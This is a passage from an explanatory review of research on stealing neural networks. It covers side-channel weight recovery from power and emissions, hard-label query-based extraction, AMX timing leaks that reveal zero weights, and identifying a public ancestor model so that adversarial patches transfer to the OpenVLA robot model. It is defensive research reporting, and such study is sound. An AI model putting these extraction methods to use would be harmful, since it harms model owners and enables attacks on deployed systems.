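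The noise estimate is indirect, and better equipment would reduce the noise. But even a tenth of the estimated noise would be several times the level at which 800,000 traces were not enough on the small network. The researchers conclude that recovering a full model will probably take new methods, not just cleaner measurements and more traces.

### An approximate copy is often enough

A copied network can work well even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a stolen encryption key has to be exactly right. If rounding makes two weights indistinguishable to the attacker, choosing the wrong one usually makes little difference. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the running total returned to its original value within a few steps in over 80% of cases. ReLU also removes errors in negative numbers by setting them all to zero.

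The copy made from 5,000 noiseless traces was as accurate as the original eight-layer network. Adversarial examples designed on this copy fooled the original as often as those designed on an exact copy.

Some mistakes in the copied weights do matter. If all the inputs to a group of weights are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight barely changes the power signal, so an attacker may recover the weights with the wrong signs. In the last layer, this error makes the copy consistently misjudge one class. An attacker can use a few labelled pictures to detect the error, then flip the signs back.

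An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can still use them and train the rest from scratch. For all three networks, recovering more layers reduced the training data needed and made adversarial examples transfer better.

### Combining side channels with queries

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues use a side channel only to find out whether a neuron is on or off, then calculate the weights from the inputs. A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it is negative. On the microcontroller they attacked, the program applies this rule by combining the sum with either 32 ones or 32 zeros, and the difference is easy to see in the chip's emissions.

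The attacker starts with one input that turns the neuron on and another that turns it off. By repeatedly testing the midpoint, they find an input where the weighted sum is almost exactly zero. Each such input gives one equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

For example, if the sum is zero for the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 0), then w₁, w₂ and b must be in the ratio 1 : 2 : −3. The overall scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it. The attacker finds the sign by testing which choice gives consistent equations in the next layer.

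The attack used about 67 million queries to copy a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights, and the copy gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of test images. It used about 460,000 queries to copy a shortened version of MobileNet with 5,234 weights, and that copy agreed with the original 88.4% of the time. Over 95% of the adversarial examples designed on each copy also fooled the original.

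These results assume that the attacker can read a neuron's state perfectly from one trace. Coqueret and colleagues checked that they could read the states of 12 neurons on the real chip, but didn't make every measurement needed to copy a whole network. The attacker must also know the architecture, which has to use ReLU. Errors again grew with depth, from about 0.000002 in MobileNet's first layer to 0.05 in its eleventh. Most of the disagreement came from the final layer, which has no ReLU, so the researchers had to train it instead.

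Some attacks of this kind need no side channel. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe one that uses only the victim's top label. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) show that a single neuron that is almost always on can block earlier label-only attacks, and that finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They propose using several layers together to get around this.

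### Finding which weights are zero

An attacker might also seek only partial information about the weights. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX, the matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors, works faster when the matrices contain zeros. A thousand multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when the matrices had no zeros and 39,000 when they were all zeros.

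Their attacker is an ordinary program on the victim's server that sends inputs to the model and times the responses. Changing an input from zero to another number slows the calculation only if that input's weight isn't zero. The researchers timed many random inputs and, in 50 minutes, correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero. The attack doesn't need a shared cache, and the researchers expect it to work on enclaves too.

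The victim model had only one layer, so the attacker could choose the input to every weight directly, which isn't possible in the later layers of a deeper network. As a defence, Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping AMX active all the time, because the timing differences are significant only after it has been idle. This would use between 2.6% and 12.3% more power.

It is unclear how useful a list of which weights are zero would be. Rakin argues on Computer Architecture Today that rough information about weights, such as which are zero or how many bits each uses, could help an attacker train a copy that behaves like the victim. Dizani and colleagues suggest that this information could also improve adversarial examples, but didn't test this.

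### When the secret is only which model

If Rakin is right that most applications use a version of a known model, an attacker often only needs to learn which one. Choosing among PyTorch's 36 image architectures takes only about five bits. The attacker might not need a side channel for this, since they could design adversarial examples on each candidate and see which ones fool the victim's model.

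Even so, those few bits can be valuable if the victim started from a public model, because the attacker can then download weights similar to the victim's. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a robot-control model built from the public model Prismatic-7B. Image patches designed on Prismatic disrupted OpenVLA the most. Patches designed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same type of language model but processes images differently, were less effective. Patches designed on PaliGemma-3B, which differs in both respects, did little better than random patches.

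Keeping an architecture secret matters more when the design is original, because an attacker can't find it by trying published ones. Secrecy also protects the weights to some extent, since attacks based on power or emissions require the attacker to know the architecture first. But the tests of adversarial examples used LeNet, VGG-7 and ResNet18, which are all published designs, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from stealing an original one.
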